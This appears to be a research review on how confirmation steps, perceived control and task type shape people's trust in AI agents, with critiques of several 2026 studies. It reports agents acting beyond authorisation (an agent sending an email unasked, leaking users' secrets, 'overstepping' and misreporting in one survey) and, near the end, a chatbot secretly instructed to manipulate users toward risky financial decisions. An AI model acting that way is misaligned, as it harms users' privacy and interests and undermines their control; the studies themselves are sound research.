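| GPT-5.5 | 370 | 7 | 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 358 | 19 | 27 |

An agent that used GPT-5.5 would send far fewer secrets without asking, but it would also interrupt people about many harmless messages. The experiment can't show how people would react to these interruptions, because only three participants experienced a false alarm. The researchers suspect that unnecessary questions make people feel less in control. If so, a detector that protects people better could also reduce their sense of control.

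### Does feeling in control lead to trust?

Zhang and colleagues propose that risk-contingent confirmation increases trust in the agent by making people feel more in control. They tested this with a mediation analysis. The risk-contingent agent raised perceived control by 0.48 points, and each extra point of perceived control was associated with 0.42 points more trust. The indirect effect through perceived control is therefore 0.48 × 0.42 = 0.20 points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.39), about two-fifths of the gain in trust.

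Random assignment supports the claim that the agent affected perceived control, but not the claim that perceived control affected trust. Participants rated control and trust in the same survey after the chat, so the analysis assumes that control came first.

Trust could instead have increased people's sense of control. Suppose people came to trust the agent because it stopped at the right moments, and each extra point of trust made them rate their control 0.4 points higher. The 0.49-point gain in trust would then explain 0.49 × 0.4 = 0.20 points of the gain in control. An analysis that put trust first could look just as convincing. The researchers' model fitted the data almost perfectly, but it placed so few restrictions on the data that a good fit is weak evidence for the direction of the effect.

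The two ratings could also have a common cause. Someone who watches an agent tell their colleagues about their debts will probably feel less in control and trust the agent less, even if neither feeling causes the other. The questions also overlap. The control items were about whether people could control who had access to their personal information, and one of the trust items was "This AI agent provides security", so a person thinking about the same leak could give a low answer to both.

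Zhang and colleagues conclude that the risk-contingent agent affected trust only through perceived control. But their estimate for the path through perceived usefulness was also 0.20 points. That path just missed statistical significance (confidence interval −0.01 to 0.42) and the path through control just reached it, which is too small a difference to justify accepting one and dismissing the other. It is quite possible that people trusted the agent more partly because they found it more useful.

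A better test would change perceived control and nothing else. For example, everyone could use the same agent, but only half would learn that they could recall a message within a minute. If that group felt more in control and trusted the agent more, the agent's behaviour couldn't explain the difference. Asking about control halfway through the chat and about trust at the end would help a little, though an early leak could still lower both.

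### Robots that disobey

Experiments with robots give another reason to doubt that control is the main route to trust. *The Influence of Robot Autonomy on Sense of Control and Trust* (Woźniak, De Tommaso and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments in which participants chose a box for an on-screen robot to collect. Each box was worth points. Some robots could ignore the choice and collect a different box. A helpful robot did this to get the participant a better result, while a same-outcome robot collected a different box worth the same number of points. Participants then played a trust game.

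People generally trusted the helpful robot more than the same-outcome robot, except when the helpful robot disobeyed to avoid losses but did so unreliably. They didn't always feel more in control of the robot they trusted more. They felt more in control of the same-outcome robot in the first two experiments and of the helpful robot in the last two.

Woźniak and colleagues attribute the reversal to the other robots in the session. The first two experiments also included a robot that always obeyed and one that acted at random, but the last two didn't. People may have judged their control over each robot partly by comparing it with the others. If so, a rating of 4 out of 5 for an email agent could mean different things depending on whether the person has just used a more obedient agent or a more erratic one.

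Woźniak and colleagues report that trust was unrelated to perceived control, but their results are also compatible with a weak or moderate relationship. *Supplementary Materials S3* contains 14 correlations between the two, one for each robot in each experiment. Twelve aren't statistically significant, but 11 of the 14 are positive and the average is 0.16. The *p*-values imply that each experiment had only about 40 people. With a sample that small, a correlation of 0.16 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.5.

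Results in the same document suggest why correlations across people may be the wrong test. People's ratings of their control over one helpful robot correlated with their ratings for another at 0.85 in the third experiment and 0.82 in the fourth. Someone who felt in control of one robot usually felt in control of the other, or at least tended to give high ratings. For trust, the equivalent correlations were 0.05 and −0.01. Either people's trust depended almost entirely on the particular robot, or a single trust game was too noisy to measure it well.

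Differences in perceived control between people seem to reflect the person more than the robot. Researchers could learn more by testing whether someone trusts a robot more when they feel more in control of it than of another robot. They could do this with the same data by comparing each person's ratings with that person's own average.

Zhang and colleagues may have found a stronger link because they measured both control and trust with questionnaires. People who tend to give positive answers would score higher on both. Control may also matter more when an agent can reveal someone's secrets than when a robot can lose them a few points. The two sets of experiments differ in too many ways to show which explanation is right.

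Perceived control can also change from moment to moment within a session. In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency* (Ciardo et al., 2020), people performed a task alone or with a robot that could also act. When participants acted successfully, they felt less control over the outcome if the robot could have acted but didn't than if they were alone. An air pump with the same influence on the task did not have this effect. People using an email agent might likewise feel slightly less responsible for an email they wrote themselves because the agent could have written it.

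### When asking permission makes little difference

In *Balancing automation and control*, Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues (2026) tested a confirmation step in a lower-stakes setting. Employed adults in Germany asked a chatbot to request a business trip from Hamburg to Munich for a fictional employee. The chatbot ran on a version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. One version of the chatbot submitted the request as soon as it had the details it needed, while the other summarised them and waited for the participant to confirm.

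Participants then rated their autonomy with six statements, including "I could control how the tasks were done", so this is close to a measure of perceived control. They also rated their trust in the chatbot and its transparency, ease of use and usefulness. Among the 462 people in the analysis, confirmation had no significant effect on any individual rating. It had a small effect on all five combined (*p* = 0.047), but that doesn't show which ratings changed or whether they rose or fell.

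With about 230 people per group, the study would probably have detected a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, about the size of the gain in control in the group-chat experiment. It could easily have missed a smaller one. The published results give no group averages, so they don't show whether confirmation tended to help or harm.

The task may explain the lack of a clear effect. Participants had just typed the details of the trip, so confirming them added little, and a mistake would have affected only a fictional employee. Perhaps confirmation increases perceived control only when people can imagine wanting to refuse, as they easily could if asked to approve a message about their own therapist.

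Other studies have varied an agent's autonomy without measuring how much control people felt. In *The autonomy equation*, Geninatti Cossatin, Ferrero and colleagues (2026) studied 230 people using software for routine office work. One version had no AI automation, another had an agent that asked before acting, and a third had an agent that handled low-stakes tasks without asking.

With both agents, over 82% of the actions taken were correct (precision), compared with 65% for the manual version. The more autonomous agent completed 63% of the necessary work (recall), compared with 14%. Both agents also reduced workload. Despite these large gains in productivity, trust in the agents was only equal to or slightly higher than trust in the manual version.

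Geninatti Cossatin and colleagues also measured desirability of control, or how much someone generally likes to be in charge. This trait was least related to trust when the agent asked before acting, so a confirmation step may suit both people who like being in charge and people who don't mind letting go. Because this finding is about trust, it doesn't establish that either group felt more in control.

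People can also have and use a lot of control over an agent without trusting it more. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked through six simulated everyday tasks with an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out step by step. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both, and the rest could only watch.

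Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 edited at least one, and 114 of the 124 who could change actions did so at least once. Yet neither kind of involvement had a significant effect on any of the four measures of trust. He et al. didn't measure perceived control, so participants might have felt more in control without trusting the agent more, or felt no difference.

Editing the agent's plans increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and approving its actions took more effort. People who could edit the plan were less confident in it, and those who could change actions were less confident in how the agent had carried out the task. Perhaps they noticed more of the agent's mistakes, or doubted their own corrections.

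Whether involvement improved the results depended on the task. The table shows how often the agent ended up doing the task correctly:

| Task | Agent alone | Person edits plan | Person approves actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Set and change an alarm | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

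The agent's plan for exchanging currency combined two transactions in one step, so it always missed one unless someone split the step. In the Japan trip task, the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and people could correct this only when they could change its actions. But its plan for the alarm task was already perfect, so editing could only make it worse. The differences between the overall averages weren't statistically significant.

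People were also poor at recognising flawed plans. He and colleagues asked whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result, and counted their trust as calibrated if they trusted a perfect plan or distrusted an imperfect one. For the three tasks that began with a flawed plan, only 3% to 27% of people in each group had calibrated trust. Those who could edit the plan did no better overall than those who couldn't. A current model would probably produce fewer flawed plans, so people would have less to fix but just as many chances to make a good plan worse.

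A study of robots found a similar result for trust. Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, had people interact with the humanoid robot Pepper, which seemed either more or less autonomous. The robot's apparent autonomy affected how sincere people thought it was, but had no significant effect on other aspects of trust. People's attitudes to robots before the session were associated with their trust.

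### Did anyone's feeling of control change?

The group-chat experiment shows that a session of about 15 minutes can leave different groups with different levels of perceived control. None of the experiments has reported measurements of how much control the same people felt before and after using an agent. In the robot experiments, the same people rated several robots, but their ratings only compare the robots and don't show how anyone's view of a particular robot changed with use.

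Without a rating from before the session, researchers can't tell whether a difference between groups comes from a rise in one or a fall in the other. Suppose everyone in the group-chat experiment would have rated their expected control 3.5 out of 5 beforehand. The risk-contingent agent might have raised this to 4 while the always-ask agent left it unchanged. Or the risk-contingent agent might have left it at 3.5 while the always-ask agent lowered it to 3 by repeatedly showing people messages that revealed their secrets. Both would produce a half-point difference, but a designer would conclude from the first that risk-contingent confirmation reassures people and from the second that the always-ask agent unsettles them.

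Part of the difference could have existed before the chat began, because participants had already read what their agent could do and what they would be able to control. Someone who reads that an agent will stop whenever it detects private information may feel in control before using it. Researchers could separate the effect of reading the description from the effect of using the agent by asking about control three times: before people read about the agent, after they read about it, and after they use it.

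None of the experiments reports a follow-up. Zhang and colleagues call for longer studies that vary how often leaks happen and how serious they are, and Hennekeuser and colleagues note that their ratings capture only immediate impressions. Even a follow-up a week later would need careful design, because people who had kept using the agent would be rating everything it had done since, while people who hadn't might mostly be trying to remember their first answers. Researchers could deal with both problems by leaving a week's gap and then giving everyone the same new task with the same agent. If the original groups still differed in how much control they felt, the first session would have had a lasting effect.

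## Do people trust an agent as a whole, or task by task?

People trust an agent both as a whole and task by task, but their trust depends on the task more than a single score can show. Students' trust in OpenClaw fell sharply when it sent an email without showing it to the user first, then returned to its earlier level on the next task. Expectations about an AI's accuracy carry over only partly from one task to another. Whether people want to approve an action first seems to depend mainly on what the action is, though researchers haven't yet shown which feature of the action matters most.

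### Five tasks with one agent

Pochampally and colleagues recruited 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech for their study of OpenClaw (July 2026). All had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw. The students did five tasks in a fixed order, in sessions of about 45 minutes, using invented documents and a test email account. The researchers don't name the language model OpenClaw ran on.

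After each task, students gave seven ratings from 1 to 5, with one question for each. The questions covered the agent's success, usefulness and transparency, how far they trusted it, how much supervision it needed, and how much they wanted to approve its actions beforehand and check its results afterwards. The table shows the averages for three of these, with the researchers' own labels for each task:

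| Task, in order | Stakes | Reversible? | Success | Trust | Wish to approve first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | Yes | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| 2. Draft and send an email to a professor | Moderate | No | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| 3. Compare three internship offers | Moderate | Yes | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| 4. Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Yes | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
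| 5. Check that an assignment is ready to submit | High | No | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students wanted to approve the agent's action first significantly more for the email than for any other task. They trusted the agent significantly less with the email than with the deadline, the internships and the submission check. The difference in trust between the email and the schedule wasn't significant, even though it was slightly larger than the one between the email and the submission check. Students disagreed more about the schedule, which makes a difference in averages harder to detect.

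Students also rated the email lowest for success, so they may have trusted the agent less because they thought it had done a worse job. The other tasks give some reason to doubt this, since success was rated half a point lower for the schedule than for the submission check, yet trust was about the same. But success ratings for the email varied widely (standard deviation 1.17), and a few students who thought it had gone badly could account for much of the fall in trust. Pochampally and colleagues plan to release the anonymised ratings, so others could check whether trust also fell among students who rated the email 4 or 5 for success.

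### Delegation regret

Pochampally and colleagues call the students' reaction to the email "delegation regret", their term for cases where an agent does a task well but the user regrets that it acted without authorisation. They distinguish this from two older problems. One is a loss of trust after a machine makes a mistake. The other is automation surprise, as when an autopilot does something correct that confuses the pilot. A user with delegation regret understands what the agent did and has no complaint about the quality of the work.

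The evidence comes from comments students wrote after each task about its most confusing or risky aspect. For the email task, all 20 mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One wrote that sending it unchecked might be risky, "but it did a good job with the information provided".

All 20 students raised the same concern, but the question asked them to name a risk, so even a satisfied student would probably have named one. No rating measured regret. The comment about the good job could be advice for next time from a student who regretted nothing, especially since the email only went to a test account. Pochampally and colleagues argue that students would have reacted more strongly to a real email. That is plausible, but students may have been describing how a careful agent should behave in general rather than how they felt about this one.

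It is also debatable whether the agent exceeded its authority. The written scenario told students to have the agent draft and send the email, and at least one student who objected had told it to send. Many people who say "write to my professor and send it" may expect, without saying so, to see the email first. If so, the agent followed the instruction but misunderstood what the student meant.

Researchers could test this by separating actions people requested from actions the agent initiated, as the survey in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) does. For example, it asks about a message to a person the user named and a public post the user never asked for. For each action, people choose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never". Someone with delegation regret in the strict sense would choose "Never" or "Ask me first" for the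 post. The student who told OpenClaw to send the email would presumably choose "Ask me first" even for the message.

Delegation regret may also be stronger among beginners. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) asked 73 experienced users about 23 ways an agent can depart from what its user expects, such as taking a consequential step without asking. People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.6 points less severe, on a 5-point scale, than people who only thought it plausible. They were also 0.87 points more willing to keep delegating. This may be because experience is reassuring, or because people who had a very bad experience stopped using agents and so weren't in the sample.

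These users tended to suggest changing an agent's permissions when it had overstepped its authority, and checking its work by hand when it had misreported what it did. Each response addresses a particular kind of behaviour, which fits the idea that people can stop trusting one thing an agent does and keep using it for others.

### What set the email apart?

Pochampally and colleagues argue that trust fell because the email was irreversible and visible to someone else, and that high stakes alone don't have this effect. Their main evidence is the submission check, which they labelled high-stakes. Students trusted the agent with it about as much as with finding a deadline.

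But the researchers labelled the submission check irreversible too. If irreversibility were enough to lower trust, trust should have fallen there as well. The labels seem to describe what could happen later, if a student hands in the wrong file. The agent only identified the final version and looked for missing materials, so the student could check its answer before submitting anything. The agent did nothing with high stakes, so the task is also a poor test of whether stakes matter. The researchers chose the labels themselves, and students may have thought an awkward email to a professor mattered more than the labels suggest.

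The clearest difference is that the agent itself completed the action in front of another person. In three of the other tasks, it only gave information or advice, but for the schedule, OpenClaw also saved a file without mentioning it. Eight students wrote that this surprised them, but the average wish to approve first was only 2.55. So acting without asking doesn't seem to be enough to make most people want to approve first, at least when they can delete the result and nobody else sees it.

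That leaves irreversibility and the presence of another person, which the email combined. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the two, and call for an experiment that varies them independently while keeping the stakes the same. It could use four actions like these:

| | Only the user sees the result | Another person sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| **The user can undo it** | Move a file to another folder | Put a comment in a shared document |
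| **The user can't undo it** | Permanently delete an old file | Send an email |

Irreversibility matters most if people mainly want to approve the two actions in the bottom row, whereas another person's involvement matters most if they mainly want to approve the two on the right. A designer could add an undo button in the first case, but it would help little in the second if, for example, a professor had already read the message.

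Interviews at Apple suggest that people's trust in an agent as a whole and their trust in it for a particular task both matter, as do the stakes. Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, asked 20 Apple employees to book holiday accommodation or shop online with an agent that seemed to operate a web browser. A researcher in another room secretly played the agent. Each session included a purchase and a task that involved contacting someone.

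Participants consistently wanted the agent to ask permission before doing anything irreversible, such as making a purchase they couldn't cancel. They also wanted it to ask before starting a voice call with customer service, which one participant described as "a bit scary". Such a call costs nothing and the user can hang up, so the discomfort probably came from dealing with another person. The amount of money also mattered. One participant thought people would readily let an agent pay for a pizza once it had worked a few times, but would hesitate over larger purchases.

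That participant expected a good record on small purchases to make people more comfortable with further small purchases, but not necessarily with big ones. Another wanted the agent to log in and enter the payment details by itself, then stop just before the final click. Even a separate trust rating for each task could hide the fact that this person would trust the agent with most of a purchase but not with completing it.

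Cheng and colleagues didn't measure trust with ratings, and their participants worked in technology and were talking to colleagues from their own company. The interviews are better evidence of the reasons people have for wanting control than of how common each reason is. They also asked people what they would want, which may differ from how they feel after an agent has interrupted them many times. (In the group-chat experiment, people felt more in control of an agent that asked less often, at least when it knew their secrets.)

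### Does one task affect trust in the next?

Trust in OpenClaw rose from 3.10 for the email to 3.95 for the internship comparison, slightly above where it started. This doesn't show that the email had no lasting effect, because every student did the tasks in the same order and nobody compared internships without having first seen the agent send an email. Without the email, trust in the comparison might have been higher, say 4.2.

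A larger experiment found that expectations do carry over from one task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people in the United States do three tasks with a simulated AI, in varying order. The researchers wrote the AI's answers in advance so that it was right 30% of the time about grammar, 60% about travel plans and 90% about pictures. Each task had ten rounds. In each round, people either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

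People whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Part of this could reflect personality, because an optimist will give high estimates for every task. But the AI's real accuracy in the previous task also predicted the next starting estimate when the analysis left out people's own earlier estimates. Optimism can't explain that, because the task order was random.

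Biswas and colleagues consider this carry-over irrational because, in their view, a rational person would start afresh with each unrelated task. This seems too strict. People worked with the same AI each time, and a system that is good at one thing is often good at others, so some carry-over is sensible. It misled people here because the researchers had made the AI's accuracy so uneven.

People also revised their estimates slowly within each task. The researchers compared them with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. In this case, the rule says that

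change in estimate = (outcome − current estimate) / (*n* + *t*)

where the outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, *t* is the number of answers seen so far, including the latest, and *n* is how firmly the person held their initial view. The researchers worked out *n* by asking people beforehand how one right or wrong answer would change their estimate. Suppose someone starts at 60% with *n* = 9. A correct first answer should raise their estimate by (1 − 0.6) / (9 + 1) = 0.04, to 64%. On average, people moved only about half as far as the rule required, which here would mean 62%. A mistaken expectation from one task could therefore survive several rounds of the next.

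The two studies' results on carry-over are compatible. Trust in OpenClaw fell by 0.8 points with the email. Carry-over of 30% to 40% of that drop would have lowered trust in the internship comparison by about 0.2 to 0.3 points. With only 20 students, the 95% confidence interval for average trust in that comparison extends about 0.4 points either way, so the study could easily have missed such an effect even with a varied task order.

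Pochampally and colleagues suggest another way to reconcile them. People may carry over their view of an agent's competence from one task to the next, but decide separately for each task how much control they want. The ratings fit this, since people's wish to approve actions beforehand fell from 4.65 to 2.50 as soon as the agent went back to giving advice. But Biswas and colleagues didn't ask about approval, and their AI never did anything that affected another person. An experiment to test this would need to measure both perceived competence and desired control across the same tasks.

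Trust also carries over more between similar tasks. Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, had 32 people watch a robot succeed or fail at two household tasks, either picking up objects or moving around a room. People then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it with other tasks. On average, these ratings differed from their trust in the task they had watched by 0.28 points when the new task was of the same kind and by 1.78 points when it was of the other kind. In a similar test with a simulated self-driving car, success at a hard task raised trust in easier ones more readily than success at an easy task raised trust in harder ones. By analogy, users might trust an agent with routine emails after it handles a delicate one well, but might not trust it with a delicate email even after it handles a hundred routine ones.

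### What an overall rating measures

If trust depends on the task, a study's result can depend on which tasks it includes and when the session ends. With OpenClaw, trust barely changed between the first rating and the last, from 3.90 to 3.80. If the session had ended after the email task, the last rating would have been 3.10. The average across all five tasks was 3.72, but it would have been lower if two of the five had been emails.

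When people are asked how much they trust a robot in general, they seem to think mostly of what they have just seen it do. Soh and colleagues also gave people a general questionnaire about their trust in the robot. Scores correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with trust in tasks of the same kind and difficulty as the ones they had watched, but at only 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in tasks of a different kind.

The email may also have had a lasting effect on the OpenClaw students' general opinions, even though their later ratings didn't show one. At the end of the session, after three tasks without a similar incident, they agreed strongly that they would prefer to approve important actions (4.60 out of 5). One still found it "scary to see it send out emails on my behalf". But 15 of the 20 had listed security and unintended actions as a concern before they began, so the email may only have confirmed what they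 already feared.

Researchers could vary the order of tasks between people so that the same task doesn't always come last. At the end, they could ask about specific future actions, such as finding a file, sending an email and paying a bill, as well as about the agent overall. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* similarly asked each person about nine randomly selected tasks, though people only read about them. After real use, such questions could show whether a badly handled email had made someone distrust the agent or only want to read their emails before it sends them.

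## Can a single session change how much people trust an AI?

A single session can change how much people trust the AI they have just used, especially if they are new to it. Researchers have measured modest average increases in trust, though poor comparisons may explain part of them. It is harder to show that a session changes people's attitude to AI in general. An AI's manner can also raise trust without making the AI more trustworthy.

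### Why newcomers' trust should move most

A simple model treats trust as a person's estimate of how often an AI succeeds. The person keeps two running totals, *a* for successes and *b* for failures, and

trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Each success adds 1 to *a* and each failure adds 1 to *b*. The starting totals represent what the person believes before the session and how firmly they believe it. A newcomer to an email agent might start with 2 and 2, while a practised user who has seen 60 good emails and 20 bad ones starts with 60 and 20. Suppose the agent then writes eight good emails, followed by a bad one:

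| | Before the session | After eight good emails | After one bad email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 2/4 = 0.50 | 10/12 = 0.83 | 10/13 = 0.77 |
| Practised user | 60/80 = 0.75 | 68/88 = 0.77 | 68/89 = 0.76 |

The eight good emails raise the newcomer's trust by 0.33 and the practised user's by only 0.02. The same experiment could therefore find a large effect with first-time users and almost none with regular users, and both results could be correct.

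The model comes from *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020), in which failures can also count for more or less than successes. *TIP* (2023) extends it to teams of several people and robots, and treats the starting totals as experience from before the first interaction. In the extended model, hearing that a colleague trusts a robot more than you do counts as a good experience with the robot, and it counts for more if you trust the colleague. A newcomer who has heard a friend praise an email agent might therefore start well above 0.50.

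When successes and failures count equally, this is the same rule as in Biswas and colleagues' study, where people adjusted only about half as much as the rule required. If the newcomer also adjusted by about half as much after each email, their trust would reach about 0.71 instead of 0.83.

### Do failures count for more?

Guo and Yang tested their model on data from 39 people who had each spent about an hour supervising four simulated drones. The drones looked for threats and were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. People rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The researchers fitted the model to each person's first ten ratings and gave it one more rating every ten trials. The model's typical error was 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two earlier models.

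For most people, a failure changed trust more than a success did. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) reports the same pattern from a similar model that updates its trust estimate during a task as well as at the end.

However, a failure can have a larger effect even if people weigh successes and failures equally. When the newcomer's trust is at 0.83, another good email would raise it to only 0.85, but a bad one would lower it to 0.77, a change five times as large before rounding. The newcomer already expects success, so they learn more from a failure. A study in which one mistake undoes several successes therefore doesn't prove that people give mistakes extra weight. Guo and Yang have better evidence, because they estimated the two weights separately.

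Unequal weights also affect where trust ends up. If an agent succeeds a share *r* of the time, and a success has weight *s* and a failure has weight *f*, trust eventually settles at

*rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

Someone who counts each failure twice would settle at a trust level of 0.82 for an agent that is right 90% of the time, and 0.54 for one that is right 70% of the time. Both figures underestimate the agent's accuracy, and more experience wouldn't correct them. They could still be sensible levels of willingness to depend on the agent if the harm from a bad email outweighs the benefit of a good one.

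Guo and Yang suggest that the first failure a person sees may lower trust a lot, while the same failure later may not. Most participants' ratings varied at first and then settled, but the study didn't compare early failures with late ones. In the model, an early failure causes a bigger immediate drop but no lasting harm. If the newcomer's first email is bad, trust falls to 0.40, and eight good emails then bring it to 0.77, the same as if the bad email had come last. An early failure could still do lasting damage with real users, because they might give up after the first email and never see the other eight.

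The model doesn't fit everyone. Some participants' ratings swung widely, and four people reported almost no trust throughout, whatever the drones did. Guo and Yang also acknowledge assuming that each result is either a success or a failure, that people see it immediately, and that the machine's ability stays constant. All three assumptions are doubtful for an email agent. The professor's irritated reply might arrive days later, and the company might replace the language model behind the agent. After such a replacement, a practised user should give less weight to old emails, which would make their trust change more like a newcomer's. A single running estimate also can't easily explain why students' trust in OpenClaw fell with one email and recovered on the next task.

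### Trust and self-confidence during an essay

In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) measured trust throughout a writing session. They had 302 native English speakers write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Participants had up to 30 minutes, and the median writing time was 23 minutes. After each exchange with the model, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it to support them and how confident they were that they could complete the task alone (self-efficacy).

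On average, trust rose by 0.111 points per exchange and self-efficacy fell by 0.115. The average participant had between four and five exchanges, so this amounts to about half a point in each direction. Park and colleagues also sorted people by how their ratings changed over the session:

| Pattern | Trust | Self-efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| Stable (never 2 or more points from the start) | 76.5% | 56.6% |
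| Ended at least 2 points higher | 15.6% | 4.0% |
| Ended at least 2 points lower | 1.0% | 27.5% |
| Fell, then recovered | 5.3% | 10.9% |
| Rose, then returned | 1.7% | 1.0% |

More than a quarter of participants lost a lot of confidence in their own ability, but hardly anyone lost much trust in the AI. The people whose trust rose by at least 2 points started at 4.00 on average, compared with 5.96 for those whose trust was stable. Park and colleagues conclude that trust rises mainly among people who begin with little of it.

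This conclusion fits the updating model, but there are two simpler explanations. Someone who starts at 6 or 7 can't rise by 2 points on a 7-point scale. And a person whose first answer was unusually low, perhaps because they misread the question, will probably give a higher one next time even if their opinion hasn't changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Trust rose even though nobody told participants whether their essays were any good. Park and colleagues suggest that people judged the model by its fluency and counted each polished response as a success. In the updating model, *a* then grows with every exchange and *b* hardly grows, even if the arguments are poor. The same could happen with an email agent, whose messages may all look like successes until someone replies.

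The researchers suggest that self-efficacy fell because people compared their own writing with text the model produced instantly. That is plausible, but nobody in the study wrote without AI, and people writing alone might also lose confidence as they discover how hard the essay is.

People whose self-efficacy fell asked the model to edit their text proportionally more often than those whose self-efficacy was stable. Those whose self-efficacy recovered asked for feedback more often than those whose self-efficacy fell. Handing over the editing may have weakened people's confidence, or they may have handed it over because they had already lost confidence.

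At the end, participants rated how much control they had felt over the writing process. Those with stable self-efficacy felt more in control than those whose self-efficacy had fallen, even if it had later recovered. The feeling of control didn't differ significantly between people whose trust had risen and those whose trust was stable, though the first group had only 47 people. In this study, the feeling of control seems to have depended more on people's confidence in themselves than on changes in their trust in the AI.

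Measuring trust so often may have affected the session. Participants had to give both ratings before they could send another request, and the screen showed them their previous answers, which might have encouraged them to stay consistent. Afterwards, 19.2% said the ratings had distracted them or made them more mindful of their choices, while 76.7% said they hadn't affected how they used the model.

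### A clear rise in the group that is invisible in one person

In *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 60 people had three conversations with a GPT-4.1 chatbot, about stress, a nightmare and leading a difficult team. They could adjust its personality with eight sliders, for traits such as vibrancy and subservience. The whole study took about an hour. Average trust rose from 3.57 before the session to 3.85 after it on Körber's TiA scale, which runs from 1 to 5. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.28-point rise was 0.15 to 0.40.

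For a before-and-after comparison, one common effect size is the average change divided by the standard deviation of people's changes. It can be calculated from the *t* statistic, which was 4.49:

*d* = *t* / √*n* = 4.49 / √60 = 0.58

This makes the standard deviation of the changes about 0.48. The average score clearly rose, but that doesn't mean the researchers could tell whether a particular person's trust had risen. Anyone who answers a questionnaire twice will give slightly different answers, even if they feel exactly the same. The smallest detectable change is the smallest difference between two scores that such noise would rarely produce:

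smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × SD × √(1 − reliability)

The last two terms give the typical error in one score. The √2 accounts for error in both scores, and 1.96 sets the threshold so that measurement error alone would exceed it about 5% of the time. The standard deviation after the session was 0.55. With an assumed reliability of 0.85, the threshold is 1.96 × √2 × 0.55 × √0.15 = 0.59 points, more than twice the average rise. Even with a reliability of 0.95, it would be 0.34.

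If the changes followed a bell curve, about 72% of people gave a higher score after the session, but only about 26% rose by more than 0.59 points, and about 4% fell by more than that. The rise is much easier to detect in the group average than in one person's scores, because averaging 60 people cancels out most of the random error.

A company could therefore show that an hour with its agent raises users' trust on average, but be unable to tell from two questionnaires whether a particular user's trust has risen. This is a problem for anyone who wants an agent to adapt to each user's level of trust. The problem is worse when trust is measured with a single question. Park and colleagues calculated that one person's trust rating would have to change by about 2 points on a 7-point scale to exceed measurement error, four times the average rise in their study.

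There is also a more basic problem with the rise from 3.57 to 3.85. The first score was for AI in general and the second was for this chatbot. Someone might rate restaurants in general 3 out of 5 and the one they have just eaten in 4 out of 5, without having changed their mind about either. "AI in general" might likewise bring to mind irritating customer-service bots, in which case a decent chatbot would score higher even if people had expected it to be decent. (Park and colleagues' first rating has a similar flaw, since it was about language models in general, but their later ratings were all about the same model.)

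Also, no one used the chatbot without the sliders. Even if trust in the chatbot rose, the study can't show whether people liked being able to adjust its personality or simply liked GPT-4.1.

### A new opinion of one chatbot, or of AI?

Researchers need to ask about trust in a particular assistant and trust in AI generally, because someone who stops trusting one email agent may switch to another, while someone who stops trusting AI may go back to writing their own emails. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that asked about both, with 488 people in the United States. Participants asked for advice from a chatbot that ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model. The researchers had secretly instructed it to steer people towards a harmful goal, such as making high-risk decisions with their money. During the conversation, 238 participants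 saw warnings that named the chatbot's manipulative tactics, and the other 250 saw none.

Everyone rated the chatbot after the conversation. They also answered the same four questions about AI assistants in general at the start and end of the study. The table shows some of the averages, all on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Statement or trait | No warnings | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| This chatbot had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 |
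| This chatbot is reliable | 4.78 | 3.23 |
| AI assistants have users' best interests in mind | 4.60 → 4.54 | 4.61 → 4.18 |
| AI assistants are honest about what they are trying to do | 5.03 → 4.52 | 4.83 → 4.26 |
| I would act on an AI assistant's advice without double-checking | 3.29 → 2.99 | 3.47 → 3.07 |

People who saw the warnings rated the chatbot's intentions 1.5 points lower than those who didn't. The warnings had much less effect on views of AI assistants in general. Ratings of whether assistants have users' best interests in mind fell 0.37 points more among people who saw the warnings. This was the largest difference between the groups across the four questions, and the only significant one.

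The updating model would predict this. More than half of the participants used AI daily or almost daily, so one bad conversation added little to their experience of AI in general, but it was their only experience of this chatbot.

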